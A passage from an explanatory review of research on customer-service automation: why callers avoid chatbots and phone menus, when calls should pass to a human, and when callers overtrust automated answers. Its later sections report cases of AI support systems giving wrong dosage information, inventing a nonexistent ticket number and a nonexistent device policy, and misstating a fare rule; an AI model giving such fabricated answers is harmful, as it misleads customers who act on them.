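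The labels mattered only when the chatbot was also the riskier route. In the main experiment, calling the two routes "chatbot" and "live agent" made no detectable difference when the stages were short. When the stages were long, the labels made people somewhat less willing to choose the chatbot. The researchers conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion, perhaps because people associate chatbots with getting passed on. The evidence for this is thin, because the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.046 on a one-sided test) and disappeared when they pooled the short and long versions.

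A further experiment, with 177 people, made the difference between human and machine more vivid. Chatbot use fell by 7 percentage points when research assistants played the live agents over real chat, and by almost 10 points when participants had to hold down a button while the agent served them but kept pressing keys for the chatbot. The chat result is more convincing, because people in a separate check without labels rated holding a button as hardly more human than pressing keys (31% against 27%). Participants may simply have found holding the button less of a nuisance.

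Suhm's field trial, which used real phone calls, supports the same conclusion. A quarter of the touch-tone callers pressed 0 immediately, but when the speech system asked callers their reason for calling, 88.5% gave it. If most of the people who pressed 0 had objected to machines in general, more callers should have resisted the speech system, but at most 11.5% did. Some callers may have mistaken the speech system for a person, and speaking may have felt like a novelty, but a good part of the evasion seems to have been a reaction to the menu.

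Callers may also avoid the machine because they resent the company for using it, a separate motive from saving time or disliking machines. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and others (2023), who found that customers dislike service bots because they see them as a way to cut costs at customers' expense. One woman in the Interactions study was annoyed that the company thought it could do customer service with a robot. English told The Seattle Times that phone systems "rob people of their dignity and force you down one path". A caller who feels this way might press 0 even when the machine would be faster, and neither the rule about time nor the chatbot experiments would explain that choice.

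### What made people more willing

In their second experiment, Kagan and colleagues showed people the average total time for each route. This version and one other had 427 new participants between them. Showing the averages raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points when the stages were long, but had no detectable effect when they were short. If gatekeeper aversion were a fixed taste, this information shouldn't have changed people's choices much. Some of the apparent aversion may therefore come from people not working out the averages, which is hard to do in one's head and much harder for a caller who doesn't know *W* or *p*.

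The other version tested the effect of honesty by comparing the original chatbot, which told people when it couldn't solve a problem, with a new one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. With short stages, people chose the honest chatbot more often, by 5 to 10 percentage points in the choices where it saved time. Honesty made no clear difference when the stages were long.

A third remedy is to shorten the wait for people whom the chatbot has failed. The first experiment showed that people choose the chatbot more often when this wait is short. The researchers used their fitted model to simulate a queue in which failed chatbot users waited 10% less than those who went straight to the agent. This alone cut staffing costs by up to 11.5–14.7%, depending on how good the chatbot was. Combined with honesty and the average times, it cut them by up to 19.7%. These peak savings came when the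 queue was of moderate length. The remedies did little when the queue was very short, because everyone wanted the agent, or very long, because people were already willing to try the chatbot.

The abstract of the later journal version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, still reports gatekeeper aversion and the finding that algorithm aversion amplifies it, but no longer mentions honesty or average times as remedies. It uses an illustrative case to argue that companies that ignore these aversions will make poor decisions about technology and staffing.

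This evidence concerns choices between service channels, not phone calls. In the experiments, participants saw the chatbot's success rate before they chose, and they could always choose the agent. In the survey, only 27–39% of chatbot users said the company had given them a choice of channels, and in the second wave 98% had typed to the chatbot instead of talking to it. A caller usually reaches the machine first, knows little about how well it works, and has to find out how to reach an agent. The experiments make it likely that callers evade machines partly to avoid a failed first stage, but they don't show how many of the people who press 0 do so for that reason.

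### Willingness and use in 2026

The research and consulting firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March. Only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service, though 49% said they would have accepted a company chatbot if one had been available. Part of this gap must come from companies that didn't offer one, so it doesn't measure evasion. Gartner attributes the low use to past experience with chatbots that misunderstood the problem, gave generic answers or made it harder to reach a person.

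Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot, or around one in five if the comparison is with the 7%. This is evidence against a general dislike of machines. An outside tool can't look up an order or issue a refund, but it is quick to try and customers don't have to get past it to reach an agent, so a failure wastes only the time spent on it. Some people may also trust it more because the company doesn't control it.

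Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A customer whom a chatbot has failed can reasonably lower their estimate of *p*, which by the rule above may make a human agent the better choice. But people who stop trying can't find out that the machine has improved. A company that replaces a poor phone menu with a capable AI voice system may therefore find callers still pressing 0 and saying "agent" before it can help them.

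## When a call passes to a person and what makes callers angry

Pressing 0 or saying "agent" works only if the system is set to transfer the call, and the operator decides in advance when it will. Transferring too early means paying agents for work the system could have done, while transferring too late wastes callers' time and leaves agents to deal with people who are already frustrated. The timing is hard to get right because nobody knows, when the choice is made, whether one more automated attempt would work.

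### What sets off a transfer

Many systems pass a call to a person after a set number of failures. VoiceDialer, which handled internal directory enquiries at Microsoft for several years, passed unresolved calls to a receptionist after four steps, or sooner if it made too many mistakes. A limit like this is easy to program, but a caller the software almost understood reaches it as quickly as one it could not understand at all.

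A request for a person is another common trigger for a transfer, and companies differ in how readily they honour it. AT&T promised in 1992 that saying "operator" would bring a human at any time. Avoca, which sells AI phone agents, advises businesses on its help pages to transfer anyone who clearly asks for a human, and warns that extra steps before the transfer make more callers hang up. But it also suggests "basic objection handling" when the AI could clearly do the job, such as booking an appointment. That could save time for a caller who wrongly assumes the machine can't make bookings, but it is another obstacle for one who knows what the machine can do and still wants a person.

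Some newer systems also transfer a call when they detect signs of anger or frustration, but this trigger works only after the customer is upset.

### Microsoft's receptionists

In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) tried to work out when VoiceDialer, an automated system that connected callers to people in a company directory of more than 20,000 names, should hand a call to a receptionist. In logs of about 60,000 calls, the system recognised a name and put the caller through 45% of the time. In another 25% of calls the caller pressed a key for a receptionist, and in 13% the caller hung up. The system sent the rest to a receptionist because it had made too many mistakes (12%) or had concluded that the name wasn't in the directory (6%).

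The researchers proposed replacing the fixed limit with a comparison of expected times. A caller can use the same rule to decide whether to press 0, but the software reapplies it after every utterance, using information from the call so far. Time already spent doesn't count, because the caller can't get it back.

Suppose another attempt by the automated system takes 20 seconds, while waiting for a receptionist and getting help takes 60. If the attempt has a 70% chance of success, trying again takes 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 seconds on average, so the system should try again. If that attempt fails and the estimated chance of success drops to 20%, the average for another attempt rises to 68 seconds, so the system should transfer the call. At a busier time, when waiting for a receptionist and getting help takes 120 seconds, another attempt would still be slightly faster, at 116 seconds on average.

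The estimates came from models trained on the call logs. After each utterance, VoiceDialer's speech recogniser produced a list of possible names with confidence scores. The models used details such as how far apart the scores were and whether the same name kept coming up. Among callers who didn't hang up, the models predicted the outcome correctly 90% of the time after the first utterance and 75% after the third. Always guessing the most common outcome would have been right about 73% and 54% of the time, respectively.

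Horvitz and Paek then replayed logged calls to see what their rule would have done. With no queue, the rule sent every caller straight to a receptionist. As the assumed wait grew, it left more callers with the machine. At waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, it shortened the average call.

These simulations assumed that receptionists always gave immediate, accurate help. They also left out callers who hung up, whom late transfers may hurt most. Some results cover only callers who eventually reached a receptionist. That makes early transfers look better than they are, because the machine would not have helped those callers anyway.

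The rule also treats each transfer as too small to affect the queue. But sending more callers to receptionists makes everyone else wait longer, so the best choice for each caller may not be the best for callers as a group. The same researchers, Paek and Horvitz, had already addressed this problem in *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (2004), which combined predictions of failed calls with a model of call volume and service time.

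### When another attempt pays only the operator

Horvitz and Paek outline a fuller model that includes costs besides time. In this model, a minute spent struggling with a speech recogniser can cost more than a minute spent waiting in a queue. The model also includes the cost of running the system, the cost of each call a person handles, and the cost of losing a caller who hangs up. The organisation that runs the system sets all these costs in dollars, so it decides how much a caller's frustration affects whether the call is transferred.

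Suppose one more attempt by the automated system takes 2 minutes and has a 10% chance of sparing the caller a 10-minute wait for an agent. The attempt saves the caller an average of 1 minute but takes 2, so the caller expects to lose a minute. If the operator saves about $5.91 whenever a call doesn't need an agent, it expects to gain 10% of that, or about $0.59. The caller is better off with an immediate transfer whenever the chance of success is below 20%, but the operator gains from another attempt at any chance above zero.

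This example assumes that the attempt costs the operator nothing and that a success really solves the problem, so the caller doesn't ring back. It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the caller hang up or lengthen the conversation with the agent. If the caller hangs up, an operator that counts only staff costs records the full $5.91 as saved, even though the caller got no help.

The example also leaves out lost goodwill, which could easily reverse the result. If losing a customer costs the operator $200, the $0.59 gain disappears once the extra attempt drives away about one customer in 340. An operator could lose customers at that rate without noticing, because the saving on agents appears in the accounts straight away, but few people tell a company that they left over its phone system.

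The extra attempt can be worthwhile overall. The operator gains $0.59 for a minute of the caller's time, or about $35 an hour. If the caller values their time at less than that, the operator gains more than the caller loses and could compensate the caller while keeping some of the gain, but callers rarely get a share of the saving.

### Waiting until the customer is angry

The best evidence on different triggers for passing a conversation to a person comes from text chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 field experiment on Taobao, the online marketplace run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service agents to supervise an AI system that handled some standard requests. The others handled all their chats themselves. A supervising agent could take over from the AI at any time, and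 software also escalated a chat when a request was beyond the AI or the customer seemed frustrated.

The researchers matched 11,069 chats that the AI had started with similar ones that agents had handled throughout. The table shows the differences.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
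| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Agent took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear difference | −0.86 |

Agents could rescue a chat when the AI had reached its limits, though it took longer. They did much worse once the software had detected frustration, which tended to happen late in the chat. They then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, although they showed as much empathy as in other handovers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think the agents had concluded that these chats could not be rescued. Pay may also have contributed, because Alibaba paid agents for this type of chat by the number they handled, without the quality bonus they could earn on others. A difficult customer therefore meant more work for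 the same money.

The figures probably exaggerate the harm of a late handover, because Alibaba randomly assigned the agents but not the kind of handover. Every customer in the frustrated group was already unhappy, while the matched chats included many that went smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as annoyed with a person from the start.

Late handovers also explain only a small part of the overall fall in ratings. When each group's drop is weighted by its share of chats, the chats that the AI finished alone account for about two-thirds of the fall, and chats with frustrated customers for less than a fifth. Customers served only by the AI were no more likely to come back with the same problem than those who had dealt with a person, but they rated the service much lower. The researchers suspect the cause was the way the AI communicated.

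### Angry callers who stay and calm callers who leave

Frustration and evasion don't always occur together. A caller may shout at the machine but keep answering its questions because the wait for an agent is half an hour. Another may calmly press 0. The quarter of VoiceDialer callers who asked for a receptionist were using an internal line to find a colleague, and many had probably simply learned which key was quickest.

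Callers may also be angry before the machine answers, for example because of a surprise bill or a week without broadband. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2004 estimate that as many as 20% of call-centre conversations involve hostile, angry or complaining customers.

In *Does Customers’ Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied callers' anger and what callers did next at a Chinese telecom company that had replaced its IVR with a voice AI system in January 2019. They used a language model to sort the transcripts of 285,106 conversations from February by emotion, and it classed 84% as neutral, 9% as positive and 7% as negative. Only 0.58% of all the conversations led to a complaint.

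Callers who sounded negative were more likely to complain, but few did. Scaled to the full set of conversations, the study's figures give a complaint rate of about 1% after negative conversations, 0.6% after neutral ones and 0.02% after positive ones. The study itself reports 26% after negative conversations and 17% after neutral ones. Those rates are higher because the researchers' sample kept all 1,665 conversations that led to a complaint but only 8,325 of the rest.

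The same figures imply that about 88% of complaints followed conversations the model had classed as neutral. Some of those callers may have been angry, since a transcript doesn't record tone of voice. Others may have been calm until they discovered that the machine hadn't fixed the problem. A system that transferred calls only when the transcript showed anger would have missed most of the people who went on to complain.

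Li and colleagues also found that negative emotion was less closely linked to complaints in longer conversations, and suggested that callers got used to the AI. It's also possible that the people who disliked it most had already hung up or gone to an agent, leaving mostly more patient callers in the long conversations.

### When voice AI replaced a phone menu

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, examined a similar switch from IVR to voice AI at a large telecom company. The two studies share an author and may concern the same company. The researchers compared call length, requests for human service and complaints before and after the switch. The 2020 working paper found that complaints fell and that demand for agents didn't rise significantly. The version published in 2023 reports that demand for agents rose temporarily,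 while the fall in complaints lasted. Callers also spent longer with the machine at first.

Requests for agents rose while complaints fell, so the rise may not be a sign of unhappy callers. The new system may have made it easier to ask for a person. Callers who would once have struggled through the menu, and perhaps complained afterwards, could now say what they wanted. The temporary rise may also have come from callers who gave up on the system sooner while it was still unfamiliar.

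Practice seems to have mattered for complex requests, where complaints fell as customers learned from earlier calls. Complaints about simple requests fell whether or not customers had used the voice AI before.

Callers complained more and asked for agents more often when the system failed to recognise what they said. A new system may reduce complaints overall while making things worse for the callers it can't understand, so averages can hide this effect. Failed recognition is also a more useful warning than anger for deciding when to transfer a call, because the system can detect it before the caller loses patience.

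The comparison was with an IVR, so the lasting fall in complaints shows only that callers objected less to voice AI than to the old system, not that they liked it as much as talking to a person. Complaints are also a crude measure of frustration, because few angry callers complain.

### What customers hold against a bot

Customers can resent a bot even when it does its job. In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) had people deal with real bots and real employees, in the laboratory and in the field. People rated identical service lower when a bot provided it. They believed that companies used bots to cut costs at customers' expense.

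The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* describes research in settings that included coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies. In some cases the researchers told participants that a chatbot was human. Participants who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right, which suggests that bots' clumsy wording isn't the only reason for their low ratings.

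Kagan and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were about equally willing to choose a chatbot or a live agent when the two performed alike. The findings are compatible because people can choose a bot to save time and still rate it poorly. Real callers may also resent a company because they suspect, often correctly, that it makes money by keeping them away from an agent. Participants in the choice experiments had no such reason for resentment.

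The difference in ratings disappeared when companies passed on some of the savings as price discounts, as you would expect if customers object to the company keeping all the benefit. The difference reversed when the bot was clearly better than the human. In one experiment, the bot was much faster and answered all the customers' questions, and people rated it above the employee. But a bot that is only as good as a person may still get worse ratings.

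Companies often give bots names and faces to make them more appealing, but Crolic and colleagues found that this can backfire with angry customers. In one experiment, participants imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Some read a more infuriating version, in which the delivery was also late and customer service put them on hold and passed them between several staff. Everyone then had a scripted text chat, either with an "Automated Customer Service Center" or with "Jamie", which had a face and called itself "I". Both chats ended with a promise that a representative would get in touch.

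Participants who had read the infuriating version gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five, compared with 2.58 for the plain system. Those who had read the milder version rated Jamie slightly higher than the plain system, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment with a sad story, people clearly preferred Jamie, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the result.

Crolic and colleagues think the human-like bot raises hopes that it can't meet. In another experiment, people rated Jamie's likely effectiveness at 5.50 out of 7 before the chat, compared with 4.94 for the plain system. Afterwards they rated the two about the same, so Jamie had disappointed them more. The researchers argue that angry customers, unlike calm ones, punish a company for this disappointment. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because a direct test didn't show that expectations mattered more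 to angry participants than to calm ones.

When Jamie fully answered angry participants' questions, they thought equally well of the company whichever version of the bot they had used. Warning people beforehand that Jamie was "just a bot" and might not be able to help also removed the extra expectations, so they no longer thought less of the company when the bot seemed human.

Crolic and colleagues also analysed real chats with a telecom company's bot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. In the 34,639 chats that customers rated, customers who both used angry words and addressed the bot by name tended to give lower ratings, though the result was only just statistically significant. The researchers thought customers who used the name were treating the bot like a person. But an angry customer might also use the name sarcastically, so the experiments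 are more convincing than the company data.

These experiments used text, and the participants imagined their anger. An AI voice agent with a first name and a natural voice may well raise expectations in the same way. But AT&T found that its callers were less satisfied with a greeting in a synthetic voice. An operator could keep the natural voice and tell callers early what the system can't do.

### Callers who fare worse

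Wang, Huang and colleagues found that when a company replaced its phone menu with AI, complaints fell more among older customers than younger ones. They also fell more among women and among people who had used the IVR a lot. Older people may have found the old menus particularly difficult because they had to remember several options and, on a mobile phone, keep moving the handset away from the ear to press a key. This is a guess, and the finding is little evidence of how older people fare when the system has trouble recognising their speech.

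Speech recognisers probably fail some callers more often than others. They do worst with speech unlike the examples they learned from, as NYNEX found when it trained one on volunteers' speech. Someone with a strong regional or foreign accent, a stammer or slurred speech after a stroke may sound far less like the training examples than NYNEX's callers sounded like its volunteers. If recognition failures make callers ask for agents and complain, these callers will have more reason than most to do both.

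A transfer rule that treats everyone the same can widen the gap. Suppose a system allows three attempts before it transfers a call, and each attempt works 60% of the time for most callers but 20% of the time for callers with a speech impairment. If the attempts are independent, about 6% of the first group will fail all three, compared with 51% of the second. In practice the second group may well do worse, because a recogniser that can't understand someone's speech once will probably fail again for the same reason.

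Horvitz and Paek's approach could help here, because low confidence scores after the first attempt would lead to an earlier transfer. But its predictions would be accurate only if the training data included enough callers with similar speech. The benefit would also depend on whether the operator's model included the burden on callers as well as spending on agents. If it included only spending on agents, another try would still be worthwhile at a 20% chance of success.

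Disabled callers also need more than one way to answer. On a speech-only line, such as AT&T's in 2016, a customer who can't speak clearly can't use the keypad instead. A system that accepts only key presses is similarly hard for someone with a tremor or poor eyesight. Some deaf people phone through a relay service, in which an assistant types out what the other side says and reads the caller's typed reply aloud. Their time to answer may run out before the reply reaches the menu. These callers still get help if the system sends silent callers to an agent, as the New England line did, but not if it hangs up on them.

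## When callers trust the machine too much

Callers can overrate an automated phone system and act on a wrong answer that was worth checking. There is much less phone evidence for this than for evasion, such as pressing 0 before the menu finishes, which may come from underrating the system. Some well-known findings about people's trust in talking machines are about something other than overtrust.

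### What counts as overtrust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a malfunctioning automated navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Workers in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

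Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People sometimes rely on a machine they doubt because they have nobody else to ask, or don't use one they trust because they have no time to start it. A phone record can show reliance at most, so the practical question for phone calls is whether callers rely on a system more than its reliability justifies.

Relying on an answer that turns out to be wrong doesn't settle that question. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability *q*, acting on a wrong answer costs the caller *L*, and checking it first costs *c*. If the check always catches the error, it is worth making when

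*qL* > *c*.

Suppose a phone company's automated system tells a caller she will get a $30 refund, and one in five such announcements is wrong. Checking her next bill would take a minute, and she loses $6 on average if she doesn't. If she doesn't check because she thinks the system is almost always right, she overtrusts it. If only one announcement in a thousand were wrong, she would lose 3 cents on average, and she would be right not to check, even if her refund never came. Showing overtrust requires knowing both how often the system is wrong and what the caller did with the answer, and an ordinary call log contains neither.

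Trust can also be justified for one function and excessive for another. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how well a person separates trust in one function from trust in another. An AI voice agent might read account balances from a database but compose its own answers about refund policy, all in the same voice. A caller who has heard ten correct balances has learned little about whether to believe an answer about refunds.

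Several kinds of behaviour can be mistaken for overtrust. The AT&T caller who gave an 800 number when the system misunderstood a question about a bill was complying, and may not have trusted the system at all. People who say "yes, please" to a recording are being polite, probably out of habit. Someone who enters a PIN into a criminal's imitation of a bank's phone line has misjudged who is at the other end, but may still judge the reliability of the bank's real system accurately.

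Mistaking a machine for a person is also different from trusting it too much. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung her about property, was an AI system. The account doesn't suggest that she relied on anything Daniel told her.

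### Admitting more to a machine

People tell automated interviewers things they keep from human ones, which can look like misplaced trust. Couper, Singer and Tourangeau (2004) tested this in *Does Voice Matter?*, using a phone survey of Michigan residents. Human interviewers called everyone, asked a few background questions, and then either continued the interview or switched the person to an automated system, which used a recorded human voice or one of two synthetic voices. In all, 1,396 people finished.

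The table shows the share of people who admitted to each item. The bankruptcy row covers only people who had recently declared bankruptcy according to court records, and it counts anyone who skipped the question as not admitting it.

| | Human interviewer | Recorded voice | More human synthetic voice | More mechanical synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks several times a week or more | 13.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
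| Has ever smoked marijuana | 26.1% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Bought or rented X-rated videos in the past year | 4.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| Has declared bankruptcy | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

People admitted somewhat more to the machine about drinking, marijuana and pornographic videos, and reported more sexual partners. The machine made no clear difference to their answers about weight, exercise and church attendance.

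Court records show that 90.0% of bankrupt people who answered the question told the machine the truth, compared with 79.9% of those who spoke to an interviewer. But more people skipped the question when a machine asked it, and the gap disappears if skips are counted as non-admissions. Couper and colleagues suspect that people say "no" to an interviewer because they feel pressure to give some answer, whereas with a machine they can avoid the question. If so, the machine mainly helped people avoid lying, which doesn't require them to trust it.

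People didn't become honest about everything, either. Among respondents whose voting records the researchers could check, 81% of those who answered said they had voted in the 2000 election, but only 68% had. Answers to this question were no more accurate when the machine asked it than when interviewers did.

Hang-ups also weaken the comparison. Of the 1,304 people switched to the automated system, 23.6% hung up before the end, almost half of them before answering its first question. Those who stayed may have been more at ease with machines than the people who talked to an interviewer throughout.

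*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) reports an experiment that randomly assigned recent university graduates to a human interviewer, an automated phone interview or a web questionnaire, then compared their answers with records. Graduates disclosed the most sensitive information on the web, less in the automated phone interview and the least to human interviewers. Their answers were also most accurate on the web. Since a web form has no voice to trust, the most likely explanation is that people are more candid when nobody is listening.

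Candour becomes overtrust only if the information is less safe than the person believes. Someone who admits to smoking marijuana in a university survey is right to trust it if the answer stays confidential. Neither study included a question about how private people thought their answers were, so neither can show that people were wrong about their privacy.

### Attachment to a recorded voice

Telephone-Linked Care was an automated system that advised people on diet or exercise. Users called it once a week for up to 26 weeks, used the keypad to report what they had eaten or how much they had exercised, and heard praise or suggestions in a male actor's recorded voice. *Research and Ethical Issues Arising from Ethnographic Interviews of Patients' Reactions* (Kaplan, Farzanfar and Friedman, 1999) reports interviews with 14 of the users.

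Three women spoke of the system with affection and kept calling after the study ended. One said, "I missed that voice," and another said she would love to meet the man it belonged to. Other users felt guilty. One woman had eaten five doughnuts in a week but could report only three, because the system asked about the previous three days. She seemed to want to confess to the other two. Nine of the 14 either wanted to explain why they couldn't follow the advice or felt that the system didn't account for their circumstances, such as a blizzard that made walking impossible.

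The researchers had not planned to study relationships and didn't ask about them directly, so they probably didn't suggest the idea to people. A later article, *Personal relationships with an intelligent interactive telephone health behavior advisor system* (2003), repeated the theme in its title and combined interviews with surveys.

The study did not test how users responded to bad advice, so we can't tell whether they believed the system when it was wrong. A person can be fond of a voice that gives diet advice without relying on it for anything risky. Strong feelings could also make people use the system less sensibly for reasons unrelated to trust. One woman started lying to it to avoid its lectures, and its advice then no longer fitted what she was eating or doing.

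Two remarks come closer to overtrust. One user wanted to meet the "doctor" on the phone to ask about the philosophy of the programme, although the voice belonged to someone reading a script. Two women talked about loneliness, self-esteem and depression in a way that suggested the system could serve as a kind of counsellor, though it couldn't. If either had relied on it instead of looking for help, that overtrust would have had serious consequences, but there is no evidence in the interviews that either did.

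Users' accounts of their own behaviour can also be unreliable. The researchers interviewed a fifteenth person, who claimed to have called regularly and described the circumstances of each call. The system's logs showed that he had called only once, so the researchers dropped his interview.

### Whether a human voice raises expectations

An experiment by Couper and colleagues found little sign that a voice makes people think too highly of a machine. Designers have long worried about this effect, and the paper quotes a 1991 review by Tucker and Jones, which warned that people who talk to a machine or hear it speak tend to overestimate what it can do. Respondents noticed the difference between the voices, rating the recorded voice 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how human it sounded, and the synthetic ones 2.97 and 2.37. But they found the survey about equally like an ordinary conversation whichever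 voice they heard, and were no more likely to hang up on the mechanical voice.

That is good evidence about surveys but much weaker about advice, because the respondents were giving information and had no answers from the machine to believe or doubt. The system also followed a fixed script, and a voice that responds sensibly to an unexpected question may raise expectations far more than one that merely sounds human.

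Laboratory studies by Clifford Nass and colleagues, which Couper and colleagues review, found that voices affect people's judgement. In one study of 48 people, a synthetic male voice influenced participants' decisions more than a synthetic female voice did, and they considered it more trustworthy. This is closer to evidence of reliance, but preferring one voice to the other doesn't show that people trusted either too much. The larger Michigan survey found no effect of the voice's gender on what people disclosed.

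Two earlier findings suggest that human-like features make people expect more competence. AT&T's callers made shorter requests after an explanation in a synthetic voice, presumably because they expected the machine to understand less. In text chat, a name and a face raised people's expectations of "Jamie". Neither study tested whether such features also make people less likely to check an answer.

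### Moffatt and the bereavement fare

The clearest documented case of a customer relying on a wrong automated answer involves a text chatbot and is described in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page saying that the policy didn't cover requests made after travel.

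Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, for C$1,630.36 in total. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and said afterwards that an agent had quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply, so talking to a person did not correct the mistake. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. The following February, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a remedy.

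Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably, since a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

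Moffatt's reliance could be reasonable and still count as overtrust. The tribunal was deciding whether Moffatt should have known better, while Lee and See's definition depends only on how trust compares with what the system can actually do. A customer can have good reasons to overtrust a system, especially when the company presents right and wrong answers in the same way.

If reading the linked page would have taken C$5 worth of Moffatt's time, it was worth reading provided the chatbot got such answers wrong more than about once in 130. A chatbot answering questions about fare rules seems likely to be wrong more often than that, so Moffatt probably trusted it too much. But this can't be confirmed, because nobody published the chatbot's error rate and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it was.

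A caller given the same answer by phone would have been worse off. Moffatt had a link to the correct policy, though no particular reason to follow it, and a screenshot to show the airline and the tribunal. The caller would have no link, and no record of the answer unless they recorded the call or could get the company's recording.

### Wrong answers by phone

Designers of early speech systems expected callers to catch many of the errors. *User Interfaces for Voice Applications* explains that if a wrong answer wastes only a little of the caller's time, it may be quicker for the system to answer without first confirming the question. This works as long as the answer makes the misunderstanding obvious, as when a caller asks about flights from Boston and hears about flights from Austin. For more serious mistakes, such as dialling a wrong number at the caller's expense, the paper suggests asking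 for confirmation or giving the caller a chance to cancel.

Neither safeguard would have helped with a mistake like Air Canada's, because the chatbot's answer fitted the question and the customer would have said "yes" if asked to confirm the question. Better speech recognition removes many of the errors that callers could notice, but it doesn't prevent a fluent answer that misstates the policy.

Recent reports of AI on phone lines mostly describe callers who noticed the system's failures. Tahir (2025), in *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash*, reports that John McGing rang the US Social Security Administration on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The agency's AI system kept giving stock answers to more general questions, and McGing knew enough to see that they didn't address his. Someone less sure of the rules might have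 assumed that a general answer applied to their own case, but a reporter would have trouble finding that caller, who would not yet have had a reason to complain. The system handled nearly 41% of the agency's calls that July.

The most worrying phone case is Kinney Drugs, a pharmacy chain in Vermont and New York. Alfred (2026) reported delays, incorrect information and privacy concerns after the chain introduced an AI assistant, in *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*. According to Enterprise DNA's *A US pharmacy chain pulled back its AI phone assistant*, the assistant, Burt, began taking prescription calls in May 2026, and the problems included wrong dosage information. Within three months, after hundreds of complaints, the chain took Burt off incoming calls and went back to its old touch-tone system.

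The complaints show that Burt gave wrong answers and that many customers were dissatisfied, but not how many customers believed a wrong dosage. A customer who has taken the same pill for years, or who has the bottle in front of them, can spot a mistake that a new patient might miss. People who acted on a wrong answer without realizing it was wrong wouldn't have complained about it.

Other recent cases happened in text, or at least nobody has shown that they happened by phone. In April 2026 Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer a ticket number that didn't exist, according to CX Foundation (2026). A year earlier, the support bot for Cursor, a coding tool, told users that a security policy limited them to using the software on one device. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* recounts that no such policy existed and that a co-founder had to correct the claim in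 public. The invented ticket number is more troubling because it gives the customer a reason to end the conversation and wait.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Alexa+ would repeat false news stories. Gemini, for example, readily produced a podcast segment that reported a false claim about a US immigration agent's past. The test didn't involve company phone lines, and it measured only what the assistants said. A test of overtrust would also need to measure whether listeners believed the false statements.

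### Whether overtrust goes unrecorded

In Suhm's field trial, about a quarter of callers on the touch-tone menu pressed 0 immediately. There is no comparable figure for callers who believed a wrong answer, either because few do or because phone records don't capture it.

Call records probably understate overtrust. Callers who evade the machine leave a trace when they press a key, ask for an agent or join the queue. But when a caller accepts a wrong answer and hangs up, the log shows a call completed without staff, just as it does when the answer is right. A satisfaction survey straight after the call would make the records more misleading, because the caller would probably give the answer a good rating before finding out it was wrong.

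Some evasion is hard to detect too, such as a caller choosing "sales" to reach an agent faster. And some misled callers can be detected later, when the refund fails to arrive or the delivery doesn't move. That may explain some of the complaints that followed neutral conversations in the Chinese telecom study, though the researchers didn't check.

Alibaba's experiment also provides evidence against a large hidden problem. Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to come back within a week than similar customers served by agents. If the AI had often misled them, more of them should have returned. But those chats were standard text requests supervised by an agent, and a week may be too short to reveal such errors. Moffatt contacted Air Canada again within a week, but only to apply for the refund as the chatbot had advised. That would have looked like ordinary business,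 and the error came out later.

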